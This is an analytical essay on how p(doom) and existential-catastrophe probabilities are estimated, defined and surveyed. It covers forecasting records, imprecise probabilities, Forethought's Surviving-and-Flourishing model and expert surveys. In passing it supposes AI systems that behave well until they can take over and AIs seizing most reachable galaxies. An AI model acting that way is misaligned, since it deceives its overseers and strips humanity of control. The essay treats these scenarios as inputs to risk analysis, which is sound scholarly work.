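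Insurers estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor say that changing the data might change such an estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's extinction figures varied more than a thousandfold depending on which past cases he used, which supports their objection.

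Theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable model of AI. Some assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they were right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control it.

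That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Write ε for the 1% floor. Only a fraction ε of questions fall below it, and on those the forecasters' expected logarithmic scores, which punish confident mistakes heavily, differ by roughly ε. Across all questions the difference is about ε², which is tiny compared with the random variation in scores. The number of questions needed to tell the forecasters apart is roughly

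N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers are so large because the test mixes rare events with common ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. His forecasts imply that about five of them will happen, and that the chance of none happening is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. A few hundred questions about rare events would therefore reveal his error. But they wouldn't show whether someone good at predicting dam failures is also good at predicting human extinction from AI, so the lack of similar cases is a much stronger objection than the difficulty of scoring.

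Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is part of a project that may help. Harford explains that it asks AI forecasters about disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts about smaller disasters. If large AI disasters develop much as small ones do, a good record on the small ones would be useful evidence about the reliability of the forecasters' extinction forecasts. It would be less useful if the main danger is a system that behaves well until it can take over.

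Averaging many people's estimates doesn't remove a bias they share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging can also count the same opinion twice. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 2% and another thinks it is 30%, so the average is 16%. If the second person hears the first estimate and moves halfway towards it, the average falls to 9%, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

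Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can still be useful for policy. One benefit is accountability, since numerical forecasts let people see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about forecasts of progress. When they republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that Narayanan advises a long-running panel of AI forecasters. But they thought estimates of existential risk were no more rigorous than in 2024.

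### Whether the number helps anyone decide

An accurate forecast can still be useless. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't seriously consider whether people would want mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI disaster was 10% wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered virus, a coup or a gradual loss of human influence. Separate probabilities for each would help more.

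Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that the outcome depends on what people choose. He became frustrated after hearing people at AI companies talk about their "probability of doom" fatalistically, ignoring their own power to change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives 90% to doom if companies race ahead and 2% if they slow down, and is 95% sure that they will slow down. Her overall probability is

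0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.4%

A minister who hears only the 6.4% might conclude that companies have little need to slow down, which is the opposite of what she thinks. He would understand her view much better if she gave him the 90% and the 2%.

In Shapira, *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Craig Kaplan, who owns the website superintelligence.com, puts p(doom) at 10%. He thinks that giving millions of people a "personal superintelligence" would lower it to under 1%, and that networks of such systems would lower it to under 0.01%. Quoting only the 10% leaves out how much Kaplan thinks the risk depends on what people build.

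Nielsen's objection doesn't show that an overall probability is meaningless. A voter can estimate each candidate's chance of winning an election because her own vote barely affects the result. The objection is more serious for the head of an AI company, whose prediction that nobody will slow down may persuade rivals not to try.

Stating the assumed policy also doesn't make the estimate accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional ones. Policymakers also need to know what effects a policy would have, which is even harder to estimate. For example, if companies slow down only after a frightening accident, doom could be more likely in futures where they slow down, even if slowing down always helps.

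Defining catastrophe more precisely would do even less to change how people use p(doom) socially. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks AI researchers for introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "an over 10% guy". Narayanan and Kapoor think a high number has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. People who treat a number as part of their identity may be reluctant to change it. Listeners can also misread the number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, about a thousand times the figure Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. Defenders of the term reply that even a rough number distinguishes someone at 0.1% from someone at 50%, and that this difference often explains why the two want different policies.

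Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Pandemic preparation is a good candidate. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 estimate that this preparation would cost most countries only $1–2 per person per year. A government could justify spending that much without any estimate of the risk from AI.

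Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, however, saying they would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay, answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also thought policies should be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that comparisons are sometimes easier than absolute estimates, since we know that seat belts save lives without knowing a particular driver's chance of crashing. But that knowledge comes from crash data, and they would need comparable evidence about restrictions on AI.

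### Finding mistakes without data

People can check whether a set of probabilities is coherent even when they can't check whether it is accurate. For example, in Shapira, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan, a commentator on AI (not the computer scientist), put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He also gave a 5% chance that every human body would be discarded for a silicon replacement by then, and said that all biological creatures might die.

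If all biological creatures die, all biological humans die. Anyone who gives human extinction a probability of zero must therefore also give zero to the death of all biological creatures by the same date. Prakash Narayanan may have contradicted himself, or he may count people who have moved into silicon as survivors, or he may have been thinking of a date after 2050. An interviewer could find out by asking him, without settling any question about how AI will develop.

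### Consistent ranges

Critics who think a single number is too precise can give a range instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains this with an imaginary committee. Each member has one coherent set of probabilities, and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives, and the upper probability is the highest.

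Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction by some date between 0.1% and 5%, and the probability of existential catastrophe by the same date between 2% and 40%. Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe here. A committee of just two members can produce these ranges.

| Outcome | Less worried member | More worried member | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1–5% |
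| Existential catastrophe without extinction | 1.9% | 35% | 1.9–35% |
| No existential catastrophe | 98% | 60% | 60–98% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | |

Write E for extinction and X for existential catastrophe. Every member must give E at most the probability that she gives X, so

lower P(E) ≤ lower P(X)

upper P(E) ≤ upper P(X)

The example passes, since 0.1% is below 2% and 5% is below 40%. If the range for existential catastrophe were 2–4% instead, the member who gives 5% to extinction would have to give at least 5% to existential catastrophe, which is outside the range. The lower limits would conflict if the range for extinction were 3–5%, because the member who gives 2% to existential catastrophe can give at most 2% to extinction.

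The original ranges overlap between 2% and 5%, but this doesn't mean that any member thinks extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe.

Ranges for opposite events must also match. The upper probability of an event is 100% minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, so a 0.1–5% range for extinction means a 95–99.9% range for avoiding it. For a set of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers every possibility, the lower limits can't sum to more than 100%, and the upper limits can't sum to less. This follows because lower probabilities are superadditive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes, which means that the lower probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is at least the sum of their separate lower probabilities. The table meets both conditions, since its lower limits sum to 62% and its upper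 limits to 138%.

The ranges alone leave out some of what the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so is the probability of drawing yellow, but they can't both be 2/3 because they must sum to 2/3. In the same way, the ranges for extinction and existential catastrophe don't determine the range for existential catastrophe without extinction. That range is 1.9–35% for this committee, but it could be as wide as 0–39.9% for another committee with the same two ranges. Anyone who wants to report the probability of survival with a ruined future should give its range separately.

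A range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. Suppose someone would support a precaution whenever the chance of existential catastrophe is above 1%. The committee members' estimates run from 2% to 40%, so they all agree that the chance is high enough. If the precaution is so burdensome that she would support it only above 10%, the members disagree about whether the chance is high enough, and she needs to find out more.

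Someone who knew nothing could give 0–100% to both events and pass every test of consistency, but those ranges would be uninformative. Narrower estimates can pass and still be badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. If they also gave 20% to no landing, their probabilities would be coherent, but nobody should believe them. The rules of probability also can't settle a dispute between someone who gives extinction 0.1% and someone who gives it 90%, if each is consistent. Settling it would require evidence about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has enough.

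## How much lost value makes an outcome bad

Two people who expect exactly the same futures from AI could still report different probabilities of a bad outcome. One might call a future bad only if almost everything of value is gone, while the other might call it bad if humanity achieves much less than it could have.

### Moving the line

Suppose a forecaster believes the following about the long-term future. The numbers are invented, and the values are shares of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

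| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 0 |
| People survive, but almost nothing of value does | 9% | 0.01% |
| A poor future | 40% | 5% |
| A good future | 50% | 60% |

She thinks humanity has a 99% chance of survival. With the same beliefs about AI, she puts the probability of a bad outcome at 10% if "bad" means worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible future, 50% if it means less than 10%, and 100% if it means less than 90%.

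The expected value of her future doesn't depend on a line:

1% × 0 + 9% × 0.01% + 40% × 5% + 50% × 60% = 32%

But the expected value doesn't show how the value is spread across possible outcomes. Someone who gives a 32% chance to the best feasible future and a 68% chance to extinction has a very different forecast with the same expected value.

The standard definitions of existential catastrophe also differ on her case. A fall from 32% to 5% loses 84% of the expected value. On Greaves's expected-value definition, that counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%, so her probability of existential catastrophe is either 50% or 10%. Ord leaves his threshold vague. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as saying that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". This clearly covers the 0.01% future and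 excludes the 60% one, but the 5% one is debatable.

The position of the line would matter much less if nearly all futures were either very good or nearly worthless. If 10% of futures were worth nothing and the other 90% were worth 95% of the best possible future, the probability of a bad outcome would be 10% whether the line was at 0.1%, 10% or 90% of the best. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful in a world like this. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, examines three reasons to expect such a pattern. Any society good enough to survive might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. Value might have a low upper limit that most surviving societies would approach. Or the best use of resources might be so much better than all others that only societies aiming at it would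 achieve much.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt the first reason because an immortal dictator could learn what was good and still not care about it. They reject the second and are undecided about the third. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences could be far better than ordinary ones. But in straw polls, most people said they wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

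Even if the best use of resources is far better than any other, several groups might divide up space. If the groups that used their resources best controlled 30% of the galaxies and everyone else produced little of value, the future would be worth about 30% of the best possible future. A commenter under *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replied that with a huge number of groups the differences would average out, so most futures would be about equally good. But then the choice of line would matter even more. If nearly every future were worth about 30%, the probability of a bad outcome would be close to 0% with the line at 10% and close to 100% with the line at 50%.

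Lowering the probability of catastrophe can lower the expected value of the future. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of terrorists killing everyone from 1% to 0%, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable forever. If a surviving civilisation without the world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without that government and 95 with it.

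### The Better Futures model

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, separates the chance that we avoid a near-worthless future from the value of the future if we do. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays, and Philip Trammell co-wrote the mathematical supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025).

Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 that essentially guarantees a near-worthless future. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the best feasible future. Zero is the value if intelligent life from Earth dies out completely. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of the forecaster's own estimates, and a future is near-worthless if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Since near-worthless futures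 add almost nothing,

value ≈ S × F

For F, Forethought also assumes that humanity survives for a very long time after 2100. It leaves out the chance of later extinction because that chance would reduce the benefit of raising either S or F by the same proportion. S × F is therefore useful for comparing those benefits, but it overstates the expected value if the chance of later extinction is large.

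In the invented distribution, S is 90%, because both extinction and the 0.01% future are near-worthless. F is

(40% × 5% + 50% × 60%) / 90% = 35.6%

and the product is again 32%. The forecaster's 99% chance of avoiding extinction is not S, and using it as S would badly understate the danger.

The model can also compare the size of the two problems. Suppose people removed every risk of a near-worthless future this century but changed nothing else. S would rise to 1 and the value would rise from SF to F, a gain of F(1 − S). If they instead made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, F would rise to 1 and the value would rise from SF to S, a gain of S(1 − F). The second gain divided by the first is

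S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

MacAskill says in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that S above 80% and F below 10% are close to his views. The table gives results for those two figures and for three other pairs that Forethought uses.

| S | F | Gain from solving Surviving | Gain from solving Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
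| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

All four rows are correct. With MacAskill's figures, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the 20% risk of not Surviving.

The last ratio is so large because the formula multiplies two odds, S/(1 − S) and (1 − F)/F. When S is 80% and F is 10%, the ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. When S is 99% and F is 1%, it is 99 × 99 = 9,801. Changing S from 95% to 99% and F from 5% to 1% makes the ratio about 27 times larger, although nobody can estimate either quantity to within four percentage points. Forethought's best guess is a ratio of about 100.

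Flourishing is the bigger problem whenever F is below S. MacAskill accepts in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that the argument for prioritizing flourishing fails for someone with a very high p(doom). He cites estimates of about 4% and 1% for extinction, and Ord's 16% for existential catastrophe, to show that most people expect humanity to survive this century. Only Ord's estimate covers something close to not Surviving, because the other two leave out takeovers and dictatorships that people live through.

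The ratio also depends on where the line is. For the forecaster with the invented distribution, the ratio is about 16 with the line at 0.1%. If the line moves to 10%, futures worth 5% no longer count as Surviving, so S falls to 50%, F rises to 60%, and the ratio drops to about 0.7, which makes Surviving the bigger problem. The formula is rougher here because futures below the line are now worth 4% on average. Another commenter under *Against Maxipok* similarly objected that most of the early mistakes Forethought worries about might leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves.

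F is an average, not the probability of a good future, but it limits that probability. If F is 10% and no future is worse than extinction, the chance of a future at least half as good as the best feasible one, given survival, is at most 20%, because a higher chance would push the average above 10%. If S is 80%, the overall chance of such a future is at most 16%.

S and F may also be connected. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If people prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. Forethought compares this with the 10% average across both worlds. But F is conditional on survival, and survival is evidence that the world is well run, so F in this example should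 be 12%, which makes the gap slightly larger than Forethought says.

One reader of MacAskill's summary doubted that worlds in danger are usually badly run. The reader argued that competition between companies and countries increases the risk from AI but has also produced much of humanity's progress, so a world that barely survives might be unusually free and inventive. MacAskill agreed that competition had worked well in the past but was unsure whether it would keep doing so once science and the economy had little room left to advance.

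### Why near-best futures may be rare

An F of 10% is surprisingly low for people who expect AI to bring great wealth. To explain it, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and have ended war and environmental destruction. They argue that this world could still miss most of the value humanity could have achieved, without anyone in it noticing.

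They argue from history that people often fail to recognise terrible wrongs. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often these wrongs weren't obvious even to the victims. Today, farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. On many moral views, the present world is also deeply flawed, but for incompatible reasons. A devout believer may point to widespread atheism, a socialist to inequality, and an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. At least some of these people must be badly mistaken about what matters. This is good evidence that whole societies can miss serious moral errors, but weaker evidence that they would keep missing them after centuries of thought.

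Several such errors could produce a value-corrupting outcome, in which the wrong values steer the future. One concerns digital beings, which may greatly outnumber people. If they can suffer or flourish and people treat them as property, most lives could be much worse than necessary. Giving them full voting rights could also be a mistake, because they might quickly become the majority and take control of society. If human values have some special importance, almost everything worthwhile would then be lost.

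People could also misunderstand what makes a life go well. Today the main theories mostly recommend the same things, such as health, education and money, because these tend to make people happier and help them get what they want. An advanced civilisation could separate these effects by designing beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. Filling the galaxy with such beings would be wonderful if only feelings matter, but it would lose almost all the possible value if friendship and knowledge matter too. And if only feelings matter, a civilisation of scholars and artists would waste most of its resources.

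The number of people raises a similar problem. If the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a small and extremely happy population could have only a tiny fraction of the value of a vast one. On another view, a life adds value if its wellbeing is above some minimum and subtracts value if it is below, so a vast population of happy but very short-lived digital beings could be worse than nobody at all.

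Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many such factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation scores 100% on four factors and 10% on a fifth. Its average score is 82%, but its value is 10%. Multiplying has the same weakness here as in a long chain of probabilities, since enough factors can make any future look poor. It is also reasonable only if doing badly on one factor spoils the rest. Mistreating digital beings would ruin most of the future if nearly everyone were digital, but it wouldn't make human friendships less valuable.

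A narrow target may still be easy to hit if people aim at it. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. Future people might likewise work out what is best and pursue it. Even a weak preference for doing good might be enough, because once someone is rich enough, another galaxy adds almost nothing to her own comfort, so she might as well use it to help other people.

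But she might spend it on endless temples to her god. MacAskill and Assadi point out that people may pursue mistaken ideals, or have selfish desires that keep growing with their wealth, such as wanting to live for as long as possible. People who suspected that a moral argument would change their minds could also make sure they never heard it. More time to think would help only those who wanted to do what was right and could still act on what they learned.

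Early decisions could prevent people from acting on what they later learn about morality. MacAskill and Assadi think that some values or institutions are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. Distant star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them forever. Giving them to the first arrivals could put most of space under the control of the few people most willing to grab it, but sharing them equally would give many to people who might waste them. Control could also become permanent well before anyone settles space. A dictator who expected to hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then obtain an AI that kept him in power permanently.

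### A 20% p(doom) and a 90% chance of existential catastrophe

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI risk, points out that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. In his example, AIs take almost all of the 4 billion galaxies that humanity could reach and leave humans the Solar System. Many people wouldn't call this doom, since everyone might survive and live well. It is still an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if losing the galaxies counts as a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

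If doom means only the very worst outcomes, every doom outcome is also an existential catastrophe. Nesov's figures are 20% for doom, 70–78% for a future in which people survive with a tiny share of what they could have had, and 2–10% for avoiding existential catastrophe. These figures only illustrate what the definitions allow, and they aren't evidence that people are likely to survive with so little. Nesov suspects that some people publicly defend a low p(doom) while privately expecting AIs to take nearly everything, so he wants forecasters to give their probability that humanity will survive but permanently lose most of its influence.

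Nesov's example also shows that humanity can stay alive without Surviving. Humanity could in principle reach roughly 10²² star systems. If value is proportional to resources and the AIs produce nothing of value, a future in which humanity keeps only one of those systems is nearly worthless. It therefore counts as a failure to Survive in the model, even if every person lives happily. On his figures, S would then be 2–10%. With F at 10%, the ratio would be between 0.2 and 1, and Surviving would be at least as big a problem as Flourishing.

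### AIs as successors

One reply to Nesov is that AIs willing to leave humans a whole star system can't have completely alien values, so they would probably do something broadly good with the galaxies they took. But as Greenblatt argued about takeovers, an AI might spare people if it cared about them only enough to give up a billionth of its resources. Sparing them for that reason would tell us very little about what it would do with everything else.

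People also disagree about what would count as using the galaxies well. In April 2026, Moorhouse described two opposing views in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. On the "humanity forever" view, a great future must carry on recognisably human values, and one run by AIs might seem empty even if the AIs thought hard about morality and did nothing cruel. On the "worthy successor" view, a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps including who lives in it. People with either view would want to prevent an obvious disaster, but they could disagree completely about what should happen next.

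Readers of MacAskill's summary had a similar argument. One said that a world full of happy digital beings would be flourishing even if they outnumbered and disempowered humans. He quoted an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen told the philosopher Peter Singer that he knew of no utilitarian who would side with aliens who would be happier on Earth than we are, and Singer replied that he would. Another reader found this chilling and compared it to defending the conquest of Native Americans because the land could then support more people. This objection is partly about how the successors gain power, since someone could think that a civilisation of happy AIs would be very valuable and still think it wrong for them to seize the world.

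A forecaster's position in this dispute can greatly change her probability of existential catastrophe. Suppose she gives 20% to doom, 75% to AIs taking nearly all the galaxies and leaving us the Solar System, and 5% to humanity keeping most of them. Her probability of existential catastrophe is 95% if she thinks AI civilisations are worthless, 70% if she thinks there is a one in three chance that the AIs would build something as good as humans would have, and 20% if she is sure they would.

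Even human extinction needn't have a value of zero. Forethought thinks that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. The model is about intelligent life from Earth, so some human extinctions would count as Surviving. A forecaster who gives human extinction a 1% probability therefore can't assume that S is at most 99%.

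### Compared with what

Most people judge the future by comparing it with the present. Failing to gain a galaxy is very different from everyone dying, and it seems strange to call both a catastrophe. In ordinary speech, an existential threat to a country is one that could destroy it, and few people would use the phrase for something that merely stopped the country from expanding.

Moorhouse accepts part of this. He warns that describing a future as only a tiny fraction as good as the best one can make it sound barren, even though all its joy and freedom would be real and it could be far better than today. MacAskill answers that the present is a misleading standard. Medieval peasants might have thought that today's rich countries were just like Cockaigne, their imagined land of plenty, but we know how far these countries are from perfect. Nesov adds that we know of no other civilisation competing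 for the galaxies, so humanity can expect to have them unless it hands them to AIs.

The objection is a good reason to be careful with the word "catastrophe", but it doesn't show that the loss is small. A forecaster can avoid the problem by comparing the future with both the present and the best feasible future. If a future much like the present is worth 1% of the best feasible one, the forecaster with the invented distribution gives a 90% chance that the future is better than the present and a 50% chance that it is less than a tenth as good as it could be. She will seem optimistic to someone who hears only the first number, but perhaps not to someone who hears only the second.

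### Whether a bigger future is a better one

Nesov's example and many of Moorhouse and MacAskill's depend on size mattering a great deal. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that defining existential risk by lost value relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. Someone might think that a future with a hundred billion happy people is close to the best possible, and that filling a galaxy with more of them would add little. If she valued the 5% future in the invented distribution at 80% of the best possible instead, and counted outcomes below 10% as bad, her probability of a bad outcome would fall from 50% to 10%.

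Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value through gambles, which makes it easier to see what people disagree about. A future is worth 5% if having it for certain is as good as a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 95% chance of extinction. On their view, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than the certainty of a future that falls well short of near-best, and many futures that sound wonderful do fall that short. (They don't say that anyone should choose this gamble, since it may be wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.) MacAskill and Assadi admit that, intuitively, no future seems good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But anyone who would refuse that gamble for any future values the utopia at more than 0.1% of the best feasible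 future. On that valuation, Nesov's Solar System would count as Surviving if life there resembled the utopia.

Their main reply is that an upper limit on value has strange consequences. The value of helping people today would depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens had lived, because their happiness would already have used up part of the limit. Suffering also seems to have no limit, since a hell ten times larger is plausibly about ten times worse. If only good is limited, and the limit is low, even a tiny chance of a vast hell could outweigh every possible good future, and extinction would look desirable.

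These are serious problems for a complete theory of value, but they don't show that value is proportional to size. A person can reject both proportionality and an upper limit on value, or care mostly about what happens near her. Moorhouse accepts that someone can coherently call a future great if her own part of it goes well and the rest contains nothing repugnant, though he thinks such views are harder to defend than they seem. Anyone who holds such a view will give a much higher F than MacAskill does, even if she agrees with him about what will happen.

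### Whether anyone can improve Flourishing

Even if Flourishing is the bigger problem, people may be unable to do much about it, which MacAskill calls the strongest argument against his view. Nearly everyone wants to avoid dying, but few people worry about subtle moral mistakes their descendants might make in a thousand years. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while rules about space or the rights of AIs would probably need international agreement. Interventions may also have unpredictable effects, as in the arguments over votes for digital beings. Forethought adds that useful work could take years to develop, and superintelligence might already exist by then.

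Forethought replies that reducing the risks from AI and engineered diseases looked just as hopeless about ten years earlier, before researchers and new organisations made progress possible. People can also start with smaller versions of the problems. Rules for mining asteroids could set a precedent for dividing up distant star systems, and decisions about the values of today's AI systems could inform decisions about much more powerful ones. These are reasonable grounds for trying, but the success of AI safety research is only one precedent, and people working on it could point to a threat to their own lives.

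Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times harder to improve, so these factors roughly cancel. If Flourishing is also a problem 100 times larger, work on it would be 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on Surviving. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", which is much more cautious than its numbers imply. The caution seems right, since all three numbers are rough guesses.

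## What surveys find when the definition of catastrophe changes

The median probabilities of an AI disaster in the table below range from 0.12% to 70%. Most of that range comes from asking different people about different disasters.

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has the longest series of surveys, covering AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, summarises them.

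The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes FRI's later attempt to bring sceptics and worried experts closer together. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a panel it questioned in 2026.

Two smaller surveys covered people who work on these risks. Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran one in 2021, and the organisers of a summit on existential risk ran the other among its attendees in February 2026. The table also includes the MIT panel of 272 experts that IDM reported on.

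| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, June–August 2022 | 149 AI researchers | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
| | 162 AI researchers | The same outcome, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 5% |
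| | 661 AI researchers | The same outcome through loss of control | 10% |
| | 655 AI researchers | The same outcome from any AI advance "within the next 100 years" | 5% |
| | 2,704 AI researchers | An "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact, assuming machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Part of a sample of 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 10% |
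| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI experts; 88 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| | The same groups | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12%; about 2% |
| FRI sceptics and concerned experts, April–May 2023 | 11 concerned; 11 sceptical | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
| | The same groups | AI causes a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being or extinction within 1,000 years | 40%; 30% |
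| FRI panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts; superforecasters | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62%; 70% |
| | AI experts | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within a five-year period, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow; 10% if it is rapid |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI questions | The future's value is "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | 30% |
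| Summit on existential risk, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | 272 experts | One of 24 AI risks causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

### What the 5% and the 10% prove

In 2022 and again in 2023, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and 10% to this happening because people couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so a bookmaker could arrange bets that guaranteed a loss for any one person who held both credences.

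But nobody in the survey gave both answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that a computer randomly assigned each respondent to one version of the question, so all the respondents could have been coherent. Suppose half of all researchers are calm and would give 2% to the narrow event and 5% to the wide one, while the other half are worried and would give 10% and 20%. If two of three people asked about the narrow event happen to be worried, and two of three others asked about the wide event happen to be calm, the medians are 10% for the narrow event and 5% for the wide one.

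Medians can also mislead when someone adds or subtracts them. Suppose three people estimate two events that can't both happen.

| | Event A | Event B | Either event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second person | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Third person | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Each person's probabilities are coherent, and the group's means add up, but its medians don't. A reader who knew only the medians for A and B might conclude that the group saw no danger, although two of its three members gave a 10% chance of something going wrong. For the same reason, subtracting the median for extinction from the median for extinction or disempowerment doesn't reliably give the median probability that humanity survives but is disempowered.

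Medians don't have to add up the way probabilities do, but that doesn't explain the 5% and the 10%. If every member of a group gives the narrow event at most the probability they give the wide one, the group's median for the narrow event can't exceed its median for the wide one. So if the same people had answered both questions and produced these medians, at least one person would have been incoherent, giving the narrow event a higher probability than the wide one.

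AI Impacts uses containment to argue that if one group gives 5% to a disaster within a hundred years, researchers as a whole must give at least 5% to a disaster at any time. The same argument applied to the loss-of-control question would put the median for the general question at 10% or more, but the researchers who answered that general question gave a median of 5%. So either the groups differed by chance or the wording affected the answers.

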